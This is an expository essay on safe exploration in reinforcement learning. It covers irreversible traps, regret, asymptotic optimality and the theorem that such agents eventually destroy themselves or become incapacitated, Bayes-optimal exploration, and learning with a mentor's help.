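# How to judge whether a learning agent's exploration is reasonable when mistakes can be irreversible

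## Why exploration can be dangerous and what a standard has to judge

Exploration means taking an action partly to learn what it does, when another action looks better or safer given what the agent already knows. People and animals explore, and so do programs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Some exploratory actions can cause damage that nobody can repair, which raises the question of when it is reasonable to take them.

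Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe how sensible people explore. A driver who wants to become good on snow has to learn how the car slides, which she can't do by creeping along the main road. She drives slowly to a wide open space and tests the car's limits there. A novice pilot of a radio-controlled helicopter spins up the blades until the machine barely lifts, puts it down, and repeats this a few times. He then tries the roll, pitch and yaw controls while staying low enough to cut the power and land safely. Both learners accept a small risk to gain knowledge they will use many times.

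The environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. For the driver, it is the car, the road and the ice together. A reward is a number that measures how well one step went. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history of actions and observations. The agent may start with a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible environments before it has any experience.

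An agent usually discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is a number below 1. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* offers one natural interpretation of γ as the agent's chance of surviving each step. The choice of γ strongly affects how much weight the agent gives to permanent harm. A reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 10 when γ is 0.9. An agent with γ at 0.9 therefore treats losing its whole future as equivalent to losing ten undiscounted rewards of 1.

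Regret is the reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, write it for the first T steps as

Regret(T) = (λ* − r₁) + (λ* − r₂) + … + (λ* − r_T)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards the agent receives and λ* is the highest long-run average reward that any policy could earn from the starting state. A learner begins in ignorance, so some regret is normal. Theorists ask that it grow more slowly than T, because the average loss per step then shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like √T, it stands at about 100 after 10,000 steps, a hundredth of a reward per step. If it grows like T/2, the agent never improves. Leike, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls a class of problems learnable when some algorithm can guarantee the slower growth.

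A trap is a set of states that the agent cannot leave and from which good outcomes are out of reach. Careful skiers, in another of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, stay off a slope that runs down into a valley with no lift. In an ergodic environment there is no such valley. The agent can get from every state to every other by some suitable policy, and so it can undo every mistake. (Osband and Van Roy keep the word "ergodic" for a stricter property, that the agent can get everywhere under any policy at all, and call the weaker property "communicating".)

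### How the theory makes mistakes recoverable

A program that learns a video game can try everything, because the game restarts. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In the episodic setting, the environment returns to a starting state every H steps, so a disastrous first episode loses at most H steps' worth of reward and doesn't affect the second. Where there are no resets, theorists usually assume that the agent can reach every state again, so a mistake loses only the time it takes to get back. Moldovan and Abbeel criticize authors for presenting this assumption as a harmless technicality, when most physical systems would break long before the exploration was complete.

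In a simple bandit problem, the state never changes. The agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions, and no choice affects the rewards available later. As Liaw and Plaut (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn*, a limit on losses is then enough to limit the harm from exploring. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, trying each of N actions once loses at most N in total reward.

Liaw and Plaut removed the limit on losses. In each round, their agent sees an input and either runs an existing policy or abstains for a certain reward of 0. Running the policy is beneficial on familiar inputs but may do unlimited harm on unfamiliar ones. They prove that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough (formally, if the expected distance from the familiar case is infinite), then for some reward function, any algorithm that always runs the policy in the first round has infinite expected regret.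 This result is relevant to standard bandit algorithms because they begin by trying every action. The condition on the inputs is extreme, and real losses are limited, but the proof shows how much the usual guarantee depends on that limit.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured how resets hide irreversible mistakes in simulated robot tasks. Each task has a parameter, ρ, that ranges from 0 to 1. Raising it makes mistakes harder to undo but leaves a good route to the goal open. In one task, a robot arm moves objects on a table, and a higher ρ puts the goal nearer the edge. If an object falls to the floor, the arm can't retrieve it. As ρ increased, the share of test runs that ended in such a state rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for agents without resets and stayed at zero for agents with them.

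That zero partly reflects how outcomes are counted, since a reset puts the object back on the table. For a more informative comparison, Shaik and Venkataraman built an otherwise identical version of the task with a shelf just below the table's edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in a trap. The traps in the original task therefore occurred because the arm couldn't retrieve the objects, not because the task was difficult.

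If an agent has probability ε of falling into a trap on every step, its probability of still being free after t steps is (1 − ε)^t. With a risk of one in a thousand per step, that probability is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. For the agent to have any chance of staying free forever, its risk per step must fall fast enough that the sum of all the risks is finite.

### The two-button problem

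Suppose a panel has two buttons, A and B. One gives a reward of 1 on every later step and the other gives 0, whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent can find out which is which only by pressing one. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) describes this problem with heaven and hell as the two destinations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

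Suppose the good button is A in one possible world and B in the other. An agent that knew its world would press the right button and collect T rewards in T steps. If a policy presses a button at once, choosing A with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in the world where A is good and pT in the world where B is good. These add up to T, so in at least one world the agent expects to lose T/2 or more. A policy that always presses A loses nothing in one world and all T rewards in the other, while a coin toss gives the agent an even chance of losing them all in either world. Osband and Van Roy note that if the two worlds are equally likely, no algorithm can bring the expected regret below T/2, even when the agent knows everything about the problem except which button is which. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does more experience, because the agent can learn which button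 is good only by making a choice it can't undo.

Ignorance alone does not cause this. Hutter also describes an environment with N possible outputs, only one of which earns a reward. The agent can only try them one after another, so in the worst case it is wrong N − 1 times before it always chooses correctly. With a large N the search may take longer than anyone can wait, but the loss stops growing once the agent finds the right output, whereas pressing one wrong button forfeits every reward.

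A safe third choice reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent can walk away from the panel for a sure reward of c per step, with c between 0 and 1. If it does, its regret is (1 − c)T in both worlds, which still grows in proportion to T. Walking away is the only choice that rules out hell, and its worst expected regret is lower than the coin toss's when c is more than one half. How much reward the agent gives up by being cautious therefore depends on how good the safe choice is.

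No policy does well in both worlds, so any standard for exploration has to assume something more. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions in the literature into recoverable errors, prior knowledge and outside help. In the panel example, errors are recoverable if a door leads back out of hell, so that an agent that presses the wrong button loses only the time it takes to return. The agent has prior knowledge if one of the buttons is labelled or if it already knows a safe policy. It has outside help if somebody who knows the panel can answer a question.

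Each of these may be false in a given case, and being able to ask for help is not enough to make exploration safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes do no lasting harm.

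The way an agent is scored can also build in the assumption that errors are recoverable. Some theorists compare the agent with the best that is still possible from its current position. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in hell then gets a perfect score, because every action there is equally good. Asymptotic optimality is a criterion of this kind. It requires an agent to eventually act as well as its current position allows, and pursuing it can lead the agent into traps.

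### Outcome, decision, policy and learning rule

After a helicopter crash, an investigator can judge the crash itself, the last command, the policy behind that command, or the learning rule that produced the policy, and may reach different judgments about them.

The outcome is the easiest to see, but it is often a poor guide to the rest. If two identical agents each toss a coin in front of the panel, one may end in heaven and the other in hell, even though neither was better than the other beforehand.

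Hutter suggests counting an agent's wrong decisions instead of measuring the reward it loses. An agent with a lifetime of m steps loses all m rewards if it presses the wrong button, but Hutter would count this as one error, because nobody deserves much blame for a choice made with too little information. This is fair to the agent, but it treats a crash the same as a spilled drink. Hutter allows that each error might be weighted by its severity. If the weight is the value lost through the choice, however, the penalty for pressing the wrong button is m again.

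An action is also hard to judge without knowing what the agent will do next. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a small environment in which two policies take the same first action from the same state. One then alternates between two actions and can return to the start with probability 0.8. The other repeats a third action and is certain to end in a sink. We can't call the first action safe or unsafe without knowing which policy the agent is following. Similarly, the top half of a ski slope is harmless for someone who plans to turn off at the middle station. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies and that lists of forbidden states or actions will not capture it.

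A learning rule determines how experience changes an agent's behaviour, and the same rule can produce quite different behaviour in another environment. Shaik and Venkataraman tested MoReFree, a method in which the agent plans with a learned model of its environment, on a task where the agent must pass a region that pulls it in. The finished policy crossed at high speed and never got stuck, but agents did get stuck during the exploratory phase, and more of them did so as the region grew. An inspector who saw only the finished policy would miss these failures. Judging the safety of learning itself therefore requires examining the rule and its whole training period. A one-in-a-thousand risk may be acceptable in a single decision but intolerable if the agent takes it repeatedly.

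### Facts, evidence and belief

Whichever of these an investigator looks at, the verdict also depends on whether the investigator judges by the facts, the available evidence or the agent's own beliefs. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains how Derek Parfit separated several senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense given knowledge of all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if the agent's actual beliefs were true. Parfit held that people need all these senses and "may needlessly disagree" without them.

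A pilot keeps her helicopter half a metre above soft grass. She has inspected the blades, and the maker has no record of a failure at that speed. One blade has a flaw that no inspection would have found, and it breaks, damaging the helicopter beyond repair. Given the facts, she should not have taken off, but her beliefs matched her evidence, and on that evidence the flight was an excellent example of careful learning.

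A second pilot, on his first day, sends his helicopter straight up to fifty metres to find out what the rudder does. The air is still, and he lands it undamaged. He has probably learned more that afternoon than the first pilot would have in a week. The flight was reckless on the evidence, since everything known about beginners counted against it. But if he sincerely believed he was talented, he did nothing wrong by his own beliefs.

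Regret depends on the facts about the environment, even those the agent could not know, because it compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. Suppose a fair coin inside the panel decides, after the press, where the agent goes. Even the best policy then earns one half per step on average, so the agent's expected regret is zero. With fixed buttons and two equally likely worlds, it was T/2, although the agent's prospects and everything it could know are the same in both versions.

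Many formal definitions of safe exploration start from the agent's beliefs instead. Moldovan and Abbeel count a policy as safe at level δ if, whenever someone calls the agent back, a single return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ, averaged over the environments the agent thinks possible. In one of their examples, the agent considers two environments equally likely. It can certainly get home from a distant state in both, but by the upper route in one and the lower route in the other. Because the agent doesn't know which route to take, they rightly treat the trip as unsafe. The definition accounts for uncertainty the agent is aware of, but not for beliefs that are confidently wrong. An agent whose prior gives almost no weight to traps can pass the test and then fall into one, as the second pilot might have.

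Evidence seems the natural basis for an outsider's judgement, because an agent is then neither faulted for lacking knowledge that nobody had nor excused for overconfidence. But somebody has to decide what the evidence supports. There is little room for dispute after ten thousand recorded flights. When an agent faces two unmarked buttons, however, the only evidence is their symmetry, so the judgement depends almost entirely on which prior the judge prefers.

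### What a usable standard must do

A standard for exploration has to rule out some trials before they happen. A score can't do this if an agent can still get a perfect one after ruining everything. To rule trials out, designers can include a penalty for catastrophe in the reward that outweighs any gain, or they can set a limit on a separate measure of harm, as in constrained reinforcement learning.

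The standard must also leave room for enough learning. If it counts only crashes, a pilot who never flies the helicopter gets a perfect score. Liaw and Plaut's agent could likewise avoid mistakes by always abstaining, but it would never learn what would have happened if it had acted. How much learning is enough depends on what the knowledge is worth and how well the agent can do without it, which c represented in the panel example.

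Finally, an outsider has to be able to check whether the agent complied. Moldovan and Abbeel show that computational difficulty alone can prevent this. Deciding whether any policy meets their safety condition is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. They replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can handle, so their agent forgoes some exploration that would have been safe.

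Shaik and Venkataraman test more directly whether an agent can return to its starting conditions. Their software saves the complete state of the simulator, searches for a route back, and then restores the saved state. A failed search suggests that there is no way back but doesn't prove it. Outside a simulator, there is no saved state to restore, so an inspector has to rely on what people knew about the environment before the trial.

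## Long-run performance as the standard

Theorists often judge a learning agent by how well it performs after it has learned, and forgive its earlier mistakes. Two standards they use are sublinear regret and asymptotic optimality. Sublinear regret compares the agent's whole record with the best record it could have had. Asymptotic optimality considers only the agent's prospects late in its life, and compares them with the best prospects still open to it. The two standards are closely related when the agent can undo its mistakes, but an agent stuck in a trap can meet the second while failing the first.

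### Regret and asymptotic optimality

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of steps. It counts losses from the first step onward, so it still includes the loss from an early mistake.

Asymptotic optimality needs a measure of prospects. The value V^π(h) of a policy π after a history h is the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on, on a scale where 1 means the highest possible reward on every future step. With a constant discount factor γ,

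V^π(h) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow h. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could have after the same history in the true environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work with two definitions that Lattimore and Hutter introduced. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class,

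V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

where h_t is everything that happened before step t. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these gaps vanishes, even when some single gaps stay large:

[(V*(h₁) − V^π(h₁)) + … + (V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t))] / t → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also uses a version "in mean", in which the expected size of the gap goes to zero. This version lets the agent keep making bad mistakes forever, provided they become less and less likely.

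One of Leike's examples shows how these conditions differ. A bandit has one arm that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0, and the agent pulls the bad arm on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After a million steps it has made 20 bad pulls, so its regret is 20. The average gap in value also goes to zero. But the bad pulls never stop, and at each one the agent's value is at least 1 − γ below the best, which is 0.1 when γ is 0.9. The agent therefore fails the strong condition, although hardly anyone would complain about its performance.

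### A door that closes behind the agent

Traps have a more serious effect. Suppose an agent has a safe job with a reward of 1/2 on every step, next to a one-way door. In the room behind the door, the reward on every step is 1 forever in the good world and 0 forever in the bad world. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it goes through the door.

| Policy | World | Gap in value afterwards | Regret after T steps |
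|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the door | Good | 0 | 0 |
| Go through the door | Bad | 0 | T/2 |
| Stay at the job | Good | 1/2 | T/2 |
| Stay at the job | Bad | 0 | 0 |

An agent that goes through the door has no gap in either world. Its value in the bad room is 0, but Cohen and colleagues note that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". An agent that keeps its job fails the standard because in the good world it stays half a point below the best forever.

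To be asymptotically optimal in both worlds, the agent must eventually go through the door with probability 1 in the good world. Since it can't tell the worlds apart beforehand, it must do the same in the bad one, even if the designers think the bad world is 999 times as likely as the good one. Regret does include the loss in the bad room, but it doesn't help in choosing a policy either, because each policy loses T/2 in one of the worlds.

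### Why the agent must try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment for which some program can calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward to any desired precision. This class includes environments with traps, environments whose rules change over time, and environments that no finite list of states can describe. These environments need not restart after a failure. In one example, the agent earns a reward only when it correctly labels the number of the current step "prime" or "composite".

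For the proof, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, whatever the agent does. They call this assumption No Heaven. The agent may still receive the highest reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill most of the period it cares about. With γ at 0.99, that period is about 460 steps, because all later rewards together carry less than 1% of the weight. Designers could break the assumption by giving the agent nearly maximal rewards forever and making sure it recognized this. The agent could then stop exploring, but the designers would in effect have frozen its policy.

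The central step of the proof is what Cohen and colleagues call the Try Everything Lemma. If a situation keeps recurring and a program can recognize it, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out any given computable course of action of a fixed length from that situation infinitely often.

To see why, suppose a warehouse robot passes the top of a staircase every day. It has driven over the edge n times, where n may be zero, and it never does so again. A second world behaves like the true one until the robot goes over the edge once more, after which every reward is maximal forever. This second world is computable because its program is the true world's program with a short addition. The robot has the same experience in both worlds, because they differ only if it goes over the edge again.

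In the second world, the robot could reach a value of 1 every time it stood at the top of the stairs. But it never goes over, and by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below 1 by a lasting margin, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. To be asymptotically optimal in every computable world, the robot can't stop after any finite number of attempts. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument one step at a time to longer courses of action. An agent that carries out the first m − 1 steps infinitely often is infinitely often one step away from completing all m, so the same reasoning applies to the last step.

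The theorem follows from the lemma. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring and a course of action from there brings the event about with at least some fixed probability ε. By the lemma, the agent takes that course of action infinitely often, so its chance of avoiding the event falls to zero. The robot may go years between trips over the edge, but it will keep making them. So for any event, with probability 1, either it happens or it becomes inaccessible.

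Cohen and colleagues named the theorem for one such event, the destruction of the agent. They deliberately leave destruction undefined. The proof works whether it means that all later rewards are zero or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. The proof also covers harm to others. If the robot can recognize moments when driving forward might crush someone's foot, it will eventually either crush a foot or lose the ability to do so.

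If destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. The word suits agents in the physical world, where an agent that can act effectively can also act ruinously. An autopilot that has no way left to crash the plane, for example, has presumably lost most of its control over it. The word would be odd for a chess program, which could never destroy itself. The formal condition is also somewhat broader than incapacity, because an event counts as inaccessible if its probability at each opportunity approaches zero, or if no program could recognize the opportunities. An agent whose surroundings kept getting safer could therefore meet the condition with its abilities intact. Cohen and colleagues admit that an event could become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" that have little to do with real incapacity.

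The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because for them the lemma covers only situations that occur regularly, meaning that their share of all steps doesn't shrink to zero. If the robot passes the stairs on every thousandth step, it must keep going over the edge, but it may avoid the edge if it passes them only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because mistakes at such rare moments don't affect the average. For these agents, then, any event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

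Theorists already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement. The agent need only do as well as it can from its current situation. The comparison isn't exact, since the bandit player above has low regret without being strongly asymptotically optimal. But it does show that requiring only the best performance still possible doesn't make the agent any safer.

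The theorem describes an infinite future, so Cohen and colleagues ran a small experiment to see what happens sooner. They placed agents in a grid of 100 cells, each with a 0.2 probability of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. They tested three designs that had been proved asymptotically optimal. Thompson sampling repeatedly picks a possible environment at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. BayesExp and Inq explore when they expect to learn a lot. In 20 simulations, all three designs explored until they fell into traps. An agent that left exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were did better.

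The agents accounted for traps from the start, assuming that each cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a source of reward or a trap, which slightly overstated the danger. But they planned only six steps ahead, and only approximately, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the guarantee from that of short-sighted planning.

### What survives in Leike's comparison

Given these results, it may seem strange that anyone would recommend asymptotic optimality. Leike reached it by elimination. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* compares the main notions of optimality for agents in general environments, with these results:

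| Standard | What it requires | Result in general environments |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal reward | The highest reward on every step | Impossible where no action earns it |
| Optimal policy | The highest value in the true environment from the start | The agent would have to know the environment already |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy passes |
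| Bayes-optimality | The highest expected value under a prior | Possible, but the verdict depends on the prior |
| Probably approximately correct | A small gap, with high probability, after a stated time | Probably impossible |
| Asymptotic optimality | A gap that shrinks to zero | Possible |
| Sublinear regret | An average loss, counted from the start, that shrinks to zero | Impossible because of traps |

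Perhaps the most surprising result is that Pareto optimality rules out no policy, however foolish. If a rival seems to beat a foolish policy, the two must act differently at some point. Leike constructs an environment that leads up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the foolish policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse there, so it isn't at least as good in every environment, as Pareto dominance requires. The class of computable environments contains such an environment for every policy.

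Sublinear regret fails because of environments like the two-button panel, but Leike shows that it can be achieved in recoverable environments. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the value the agent loses from then on, compared with following the best policy all along, goes to zero as t grows. In such an environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has sublinear regret under reasonable discounting. Thompson sampling therefore achieves sublinear regret in all recoverable environments. Sublinear regret does not imply asymptotic optimality in mean, as the bandit player shows.

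This notion of recovery depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Imagine two rooms ten steps apart, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 0. An agent in the wrong room can always walk back. But with γ fixed at 0.99, being in the wrong room lowers the agent's value by 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 0.1, on the millionth step as much as on the first, so the environment doesn't count as recoverable. If the agent instead looks further ahead as it gets older, the loss from a ten-step walk eventually becomes negligible. But Leike's theorem also requires the horizon to shrink relative to the agent's age. The agent has to explore for a whole horizon at a time, so if its horizon grew in proportion to its age, it could spend a constant share of its life exploring.

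Leike concluded that asymptotic optimality is the only standard on the list that is both nontrivial and objective. Some agents meet it and others don't, and whether they do doesn't depend on anyone's prior. But he had clear reservations, because the standard gives the agent no reason to avoid traps and requires it to look inside every one in case it holds a treasure. He credits Toby Ord with the formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. And since the definition concerns only the limit, nothing that happens in a finite number of steps can violate it, so an agent could waste its first billion steps and still pass. Leike ended the comparison without settling what a good criterion would be.

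The word "objective" also needs some caution, because the definition has no prior but still depends on a class of environments that somebody has to choose. The agent at the door may keep its job if the class contains only the bad world, but must leave if the good world is added. Instead of choosing a prior, the designer has to decide whether each environment counts fully or not at all.

### Must the agent take every world seriously?

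The obvious objection to the theorem is that real agents have evidence. The robot at the top of the stairs might know a lot about gravity and have no evidence that a fall would bring endless rewards. An agent that only had to do well in worlds where physics stays the same over time could skip most of the exploration in the proof.

Cohen and colleagues tell a story that seems to support the objection. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity every day. An asymptotically optimal child would have had to jump. Almost everyone would say that the real child behaved reasonably and that a standard that faults him must be wrong.

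Replying to the objection, Cohen grants that we can be fairly sure about the laws of physics. But he thinks that under more realistic doubts, an agent must still either give up knowledge, and perhaps better policies, or risk destroying itself. A society that slowed research in some field because a discovery there might be ruinous, for example, would be giving up knowledge.

The door example supports him up to a point, since it contains just two worlds and no miracles. So does an example from Leike's thesis in which the doubt is ordinary and nothing violates physics. An agent receives a small steady reward and could instead walk down a path that gives no reward along the way. A much better reward may become available at the end of the path at any time, and the agent can check only by walking all the way. A failed trip yesterday doesn't rule out success today, so an asymptotically optimal agent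 must keep making the trip forever. If a patch of ice on the path kills the agent on one trip in a hundred, the agent will almost certainly die there.

Designers could escape the theorem by narrowing the class only if they excluded every world in which the dangerous action eventually proves worthwhile. That would require knowing a great deal about an action that nobody has tried. The reply doesn't justify asymptotic optimality as a standard, because an agent can decline to bet on a possibility without excluding it. The child thought the odds of flying were poor and the stakes high, though he had not ruled it out. The definition of asymptotic optimality doesn't account for either the odds or the stakes. A Bayes-optimal agent weighs both and may at some point stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable behaviour.

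### Patience instead of time

Asymptotic optimality goes wrong partly because it keeps moving the point from which it measures. On step one million, it compares only what the agent can still get with what it will get, and by then the loss of everything else has dropped out of both sides. A different limit avoids this. Keep the starting point at the first step and ask what happens as γ approaches 1, so that the agent cares about an ever longer future. If γ is the agent's chance of surviving each step, this means looking at agents with longer and longer expected lives. The quantity that should go to zero is

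V*(start) − V^π(start), as γ → 1

Suppose a mistake leaves an agent with no reward for 1,000 steps, after which it recovers completely, in a world where it could have earned 1 on every step. Its loss is 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰, which is almost the entire value when γ is 0.99, about 0.095 when γ is 0.9999, and about 0.001 when γ is 0.999999. If the agent instead presses the wrong one of two buttons and goes to hell, where it never earns reward, its loss is 1 at every γ. As γ approaches 1, the loss therefore goes to zero for any mistake the agent can put right in a fixed time, however long, but not for one it can never put right.

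No agent can meet this standard in a class of environments with serious traps. On the two-button panel, every policy loses at least half the value in one of the worlds, however patient the agent is. Anyone who uses this limit therefore has to add an assumption. *Dimensional regret without resets*, an essay on regret under constant discounting, assumes that there are no traps, in the strict sense that the agent can't lose any long-term value, even if such losses would average out. This assumption gives a guarantee without resets but, like the ergodicity assumption, excludes the dangerous cases.

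Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a regret bound without assuming resets or an absence of traps. The agent uses a variant of Thompson sampling and delegates some decisions to an outside adviser, who supplies the missing knowledge about traps.

The bound covers only problems with finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Designers also have to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount rate, so the limiting result describes a series of agents, each built for a longer future than the last, rather than one agent that improves forever. This is arguably an advantage, because designers must decide beforehand how far ahead the agent should care. With an asymptotic guarantee, they can postpone that decision and any question about when learning will finish.

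### Learning where mistakes are recoverable

Long-run performance is a sensible measure when the agent can undo its mistakes. A driver testing her car on a wide, empty stretch of snow should eventually learn how it slides, and if she never does, something is wrong with how she practises. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents try to make a child's world nearly ergodic in the respects that matter, so that she may break an arm while exploring but not her neck.

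In a recoverable setting, we can measure how much exploring remains. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) considers, for each environment the agent still thinks possible, the policy that would be best there. It compares that policy's value in that environment with the value the agent's current model predicts for it. The exploration potential is the average of these differences, weighted by each environment's current probability. If it goes to zero and the agent gradually switches to the policy its model recommends, the agent becomes asymptotically optimal. Conversely, if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean and each environment has a clearly unique best policy, the exploration potential goes to zero.

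The measure counts only exploration that could affect the agent's rewards. Leike gives the example of a three-armed bandit with equally noisy rewards that average 0.6, 0.5 and −1. Each pull of any arm gives the agent the same amount of information, so an agent that sought only information would keep pulling the third arm even though it is clearly bad. Exploration potential directs the agent to the first two arms, because it is still unclear which of them is better.

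An agent can calculate its exploration potential without knowing the true environment, but it needs a prior and a model. Leike bounds the shortfall of the recommended policy by the sum of two terms. The first is the model's error about that policy, and the second is the exploration potential divided by the probability that the agent assigns to the true environment. If the exploration potential is 0.01, the second term is 0.02 when that probability is one half, but 10 when it is 1 in 1,000. A bound of 10 is useless because the shortfall cannot exceed 1.

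Exploration potential is no better at detecting traps than the long-run standard it supports, because all its values are calculated from the agent's present position. If an agent is in hell and knows it, every policy has value zero in every environment the agent still considers possible, so its exploration potential is zero.

Designers who want to use long-run performance must therefore keep the agent away from traps by some other means, and a fence is not enough if the agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Under the No Heaven assumption, such an agent will repeatedly try every recognizable way out, because leaving the fenced area is an event like any other. If any of these ways out continues to have a fixed chance of success, the agent will eventually escape. Designers must either build a fence that holds against unlimited attempts or restrict the guarantee to environments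 inside the fence, so that the agent can meet the guarantee without exploring beyond it.

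## Bayes-optimal exploration as the standard

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior over possible environments and follows the policy with the highest expected value under that prior, counting the value of what it will learn along the way. Unlike an asymptotically optimal agent, it can leave the one-way door shut if the good room is unlikely enough. Many reinforcement learning researchers regard this policy as the ideal balance between exploring and using what the agent already knows, and some biologists compare animals' behavior with it.

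### How the standard puts a price on information

Suppose the agent gives the possible environments ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on the prior probabilities w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. The Bayes-optimal policy is the policy π that maximizes

w₁ × V₁^π + w₂ × V₂^π + w₃ × V₃^π + …

where V₁^π is the value of π from the start if ν₁ is the true environment, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as before. After each step, the agent multiplies every environment's probability by the chance of the latest observation and reward in that environment. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Environments in which the latest events were likely gain weight, and the others lose it.

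Information has value in the formula only because it can improve later decisions. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history, so the agent chooses among whole plans, such as opening a door, looking inside and going back if the room is bad. The value of that plan already includes the better decisions the agent will make after looking. A trial is worth making when the expected gain from those decisions exceeds the expected loss from the trial itself.

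Give the one-way door a handle on the inside, so that the agent can return after one step. The job still pays 1/2 on every step, and the room pays 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. If the agent thinks the room is good with probability q, one look is worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × γ × 1/2

In the good world the agent stays in the room forever, and in the bad one it loses a step's pay and goes back to work. Keeping the job without looking is worth 1/2. Looking is therefore worthwhile if q is above 1/11 when γ is 0.9, or above 1/101 when γ is 0.99. A patient agent should look behind almost any door of this kind, because it risks only one step's pay for a gain that would last forever.

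If the handle is removed again, going through is worth exactly q, so the agent should go only if q is above 1/2, however patient it is. It learns as much as before, but too late to use the knowledge. Two agents facing the same door, neither of which has seen behind it, can therefore have different best choices. An agent that thinks the room is bad with probability 0.4 values the door at 0.6 and should go through, while one that puts that probability at 0.6 values the door at 0.4 and should stay at the job.

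Both agents would benefit from looking into the room before deciding whether to enter. The more hopeful agent would enter if the room were good and stay out if it were bad, which would raise its expected value from 0.6 to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8. The more doubtful agent's expected value would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. Decision theorists call this gain, 0.2 in both cases, the expected value of perfect information. No amount of safe study before the agent commits itself can be worth more. A Bayes-optimal agent will therefore test a car on open snow before driving on the road, if such a test is possible and worth the time and resources it takes.

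### When a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

Cohen and colleagues work through an example with no trap, which we can picture as two levers. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onwards. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the possibility that the second lever always gives 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1 and 1/24 for step 2. The discount factor is 0.9.

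If the agent tries the uncertain lever once, at step 0, it has one chance in four of finding that the lever works. It can then earn 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's pay and returns to the safe lever, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The whole plan is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

against 0.5 for never trying. A Bayes-optimal agent must therefore explore early in its life.

Suppose that the agent tries the lever at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later ones had a total prior probability of only 1/204, compared with 1/2 for a lever that never works, so the agent now believes with probability 102/103 that the lever is useless. Another trial is worth 0.45 at best if that is true and 1 at best if it isn't:

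102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

The agent does better by taking the sure 0.5. Pulling the safe lever gives it no information about the other one, so it never has a reason to switch.

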